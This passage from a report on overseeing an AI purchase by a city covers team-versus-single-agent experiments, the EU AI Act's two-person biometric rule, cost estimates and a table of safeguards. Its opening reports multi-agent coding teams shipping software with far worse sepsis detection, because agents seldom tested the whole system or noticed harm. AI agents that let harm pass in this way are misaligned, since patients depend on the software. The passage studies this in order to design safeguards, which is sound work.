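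With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice the harm or try to fix it, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task doesn't predict its gap on another.

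Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system. In a separate test on AI-written consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethical score of teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above that of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and another Anthropic model scored the proposals.

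The city could fail in the same way, because one person fills in the template, another calls the pilot cities, and each can do the job well without asking whether the purchase is safe. The city should name one official to follow the whole decision, with the power to stop the purchase. That official should not also be able to approve it, or the supplier would need to persuade only one person.

### The two-person rule for biometric identification

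Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, will soon restrict the use of remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. A user will not be allowed to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason.

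The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The word "separately" is important. If each person would wrongly accept 20% of false matches and they work independently, both will accept only 4%. If the second copies the first, the figure stays at 20%. The article doesn't explicitly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer, so an authority that wants the full benefit should forbid it. Even then, both may make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred image.

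The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a wrong match can do great harm in these areas. It doesn't cover identification that isn't remote either. The European Commission's example is a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned fans, who have to step in front of it to get in. The city's housing system would not need two-person verification, because it doesn't identify people by their bodies.

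### What the procedure costs

Suppose the seven steps take 30 days of staff time at €400 a day, the advice centre charges €8,000, and the supplier charges €30,000 for the trial. The total is €50,000, or 2.5% of the €2 million contract. The pause and the trial also delay the purchase by about four months. If the system really would save the city €150,000 a year, the delay costs another €50,000.

Using the procedure on a good proposal therefore costs about €100,000. If it stops 80% of bad purchases, and each would waste the full €2 million, it saves more than it costs when more than about 6% of proposals are bad. This estimate leaves out the harm to applicants, which strengthens the case for the procedure, and the good proposals the procedure refuses, which weaken that case.

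Those refusals add up across checks. If each of seven checks independently rejects 5% of good proposals, together they reject 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The city can reduce this to about 10% by rejecting proposals only at two steps, the advance criteria and the trial, and using the other checks to find questions to settle at those two steps.

The procedure can also lose useful advice. Suppose the supplier's AI had suggested texting applicants to remind them about missing documents. The template has no field for this suggestion, although the reminders might help more than the ranking system. Staff could keep a separate list of such suggestions and try any that are cheap and easy to undo, without first proving they work.

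Small checks take a lot of time in total when people repeat them. The double-checks in the children's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

### Matching the safeguards to the stakes

EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to be "commensurate with the risks" and with the system's autonomy and context, but it doesn't specify how many checks that means. A simple rule for purchases like the city's can depend only on whether the organisation could bear the worst plausible loss and whether it could undo the decision within a month.

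| | Can undo it within a month | Cannot undo it within a month |
|---|---|---|
| **Can bear the worst loss** | One safeguard: a spending limit with an expiry date | Three: advance criteria, outside confirmation and a pause |
| **Cannot bear the worst loss** | Three: advance criteria, outside confirmation and a limited first stage | All seven, with investigation in stages if a trial is impossible |

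Safeguards that rely on the same model, data source or person should count as one. The numbers in the table are judgments, and an organisation should adjust them as it learns which checks find faults. It should answer the two questions from its own records, not from the proposal.

The city could probably recover from wasting €2 million. But a wrong ranking could also leave a family without a home for the winter, and that harm can't be undone, so the purchase belongs in the bottom right-hand corner.
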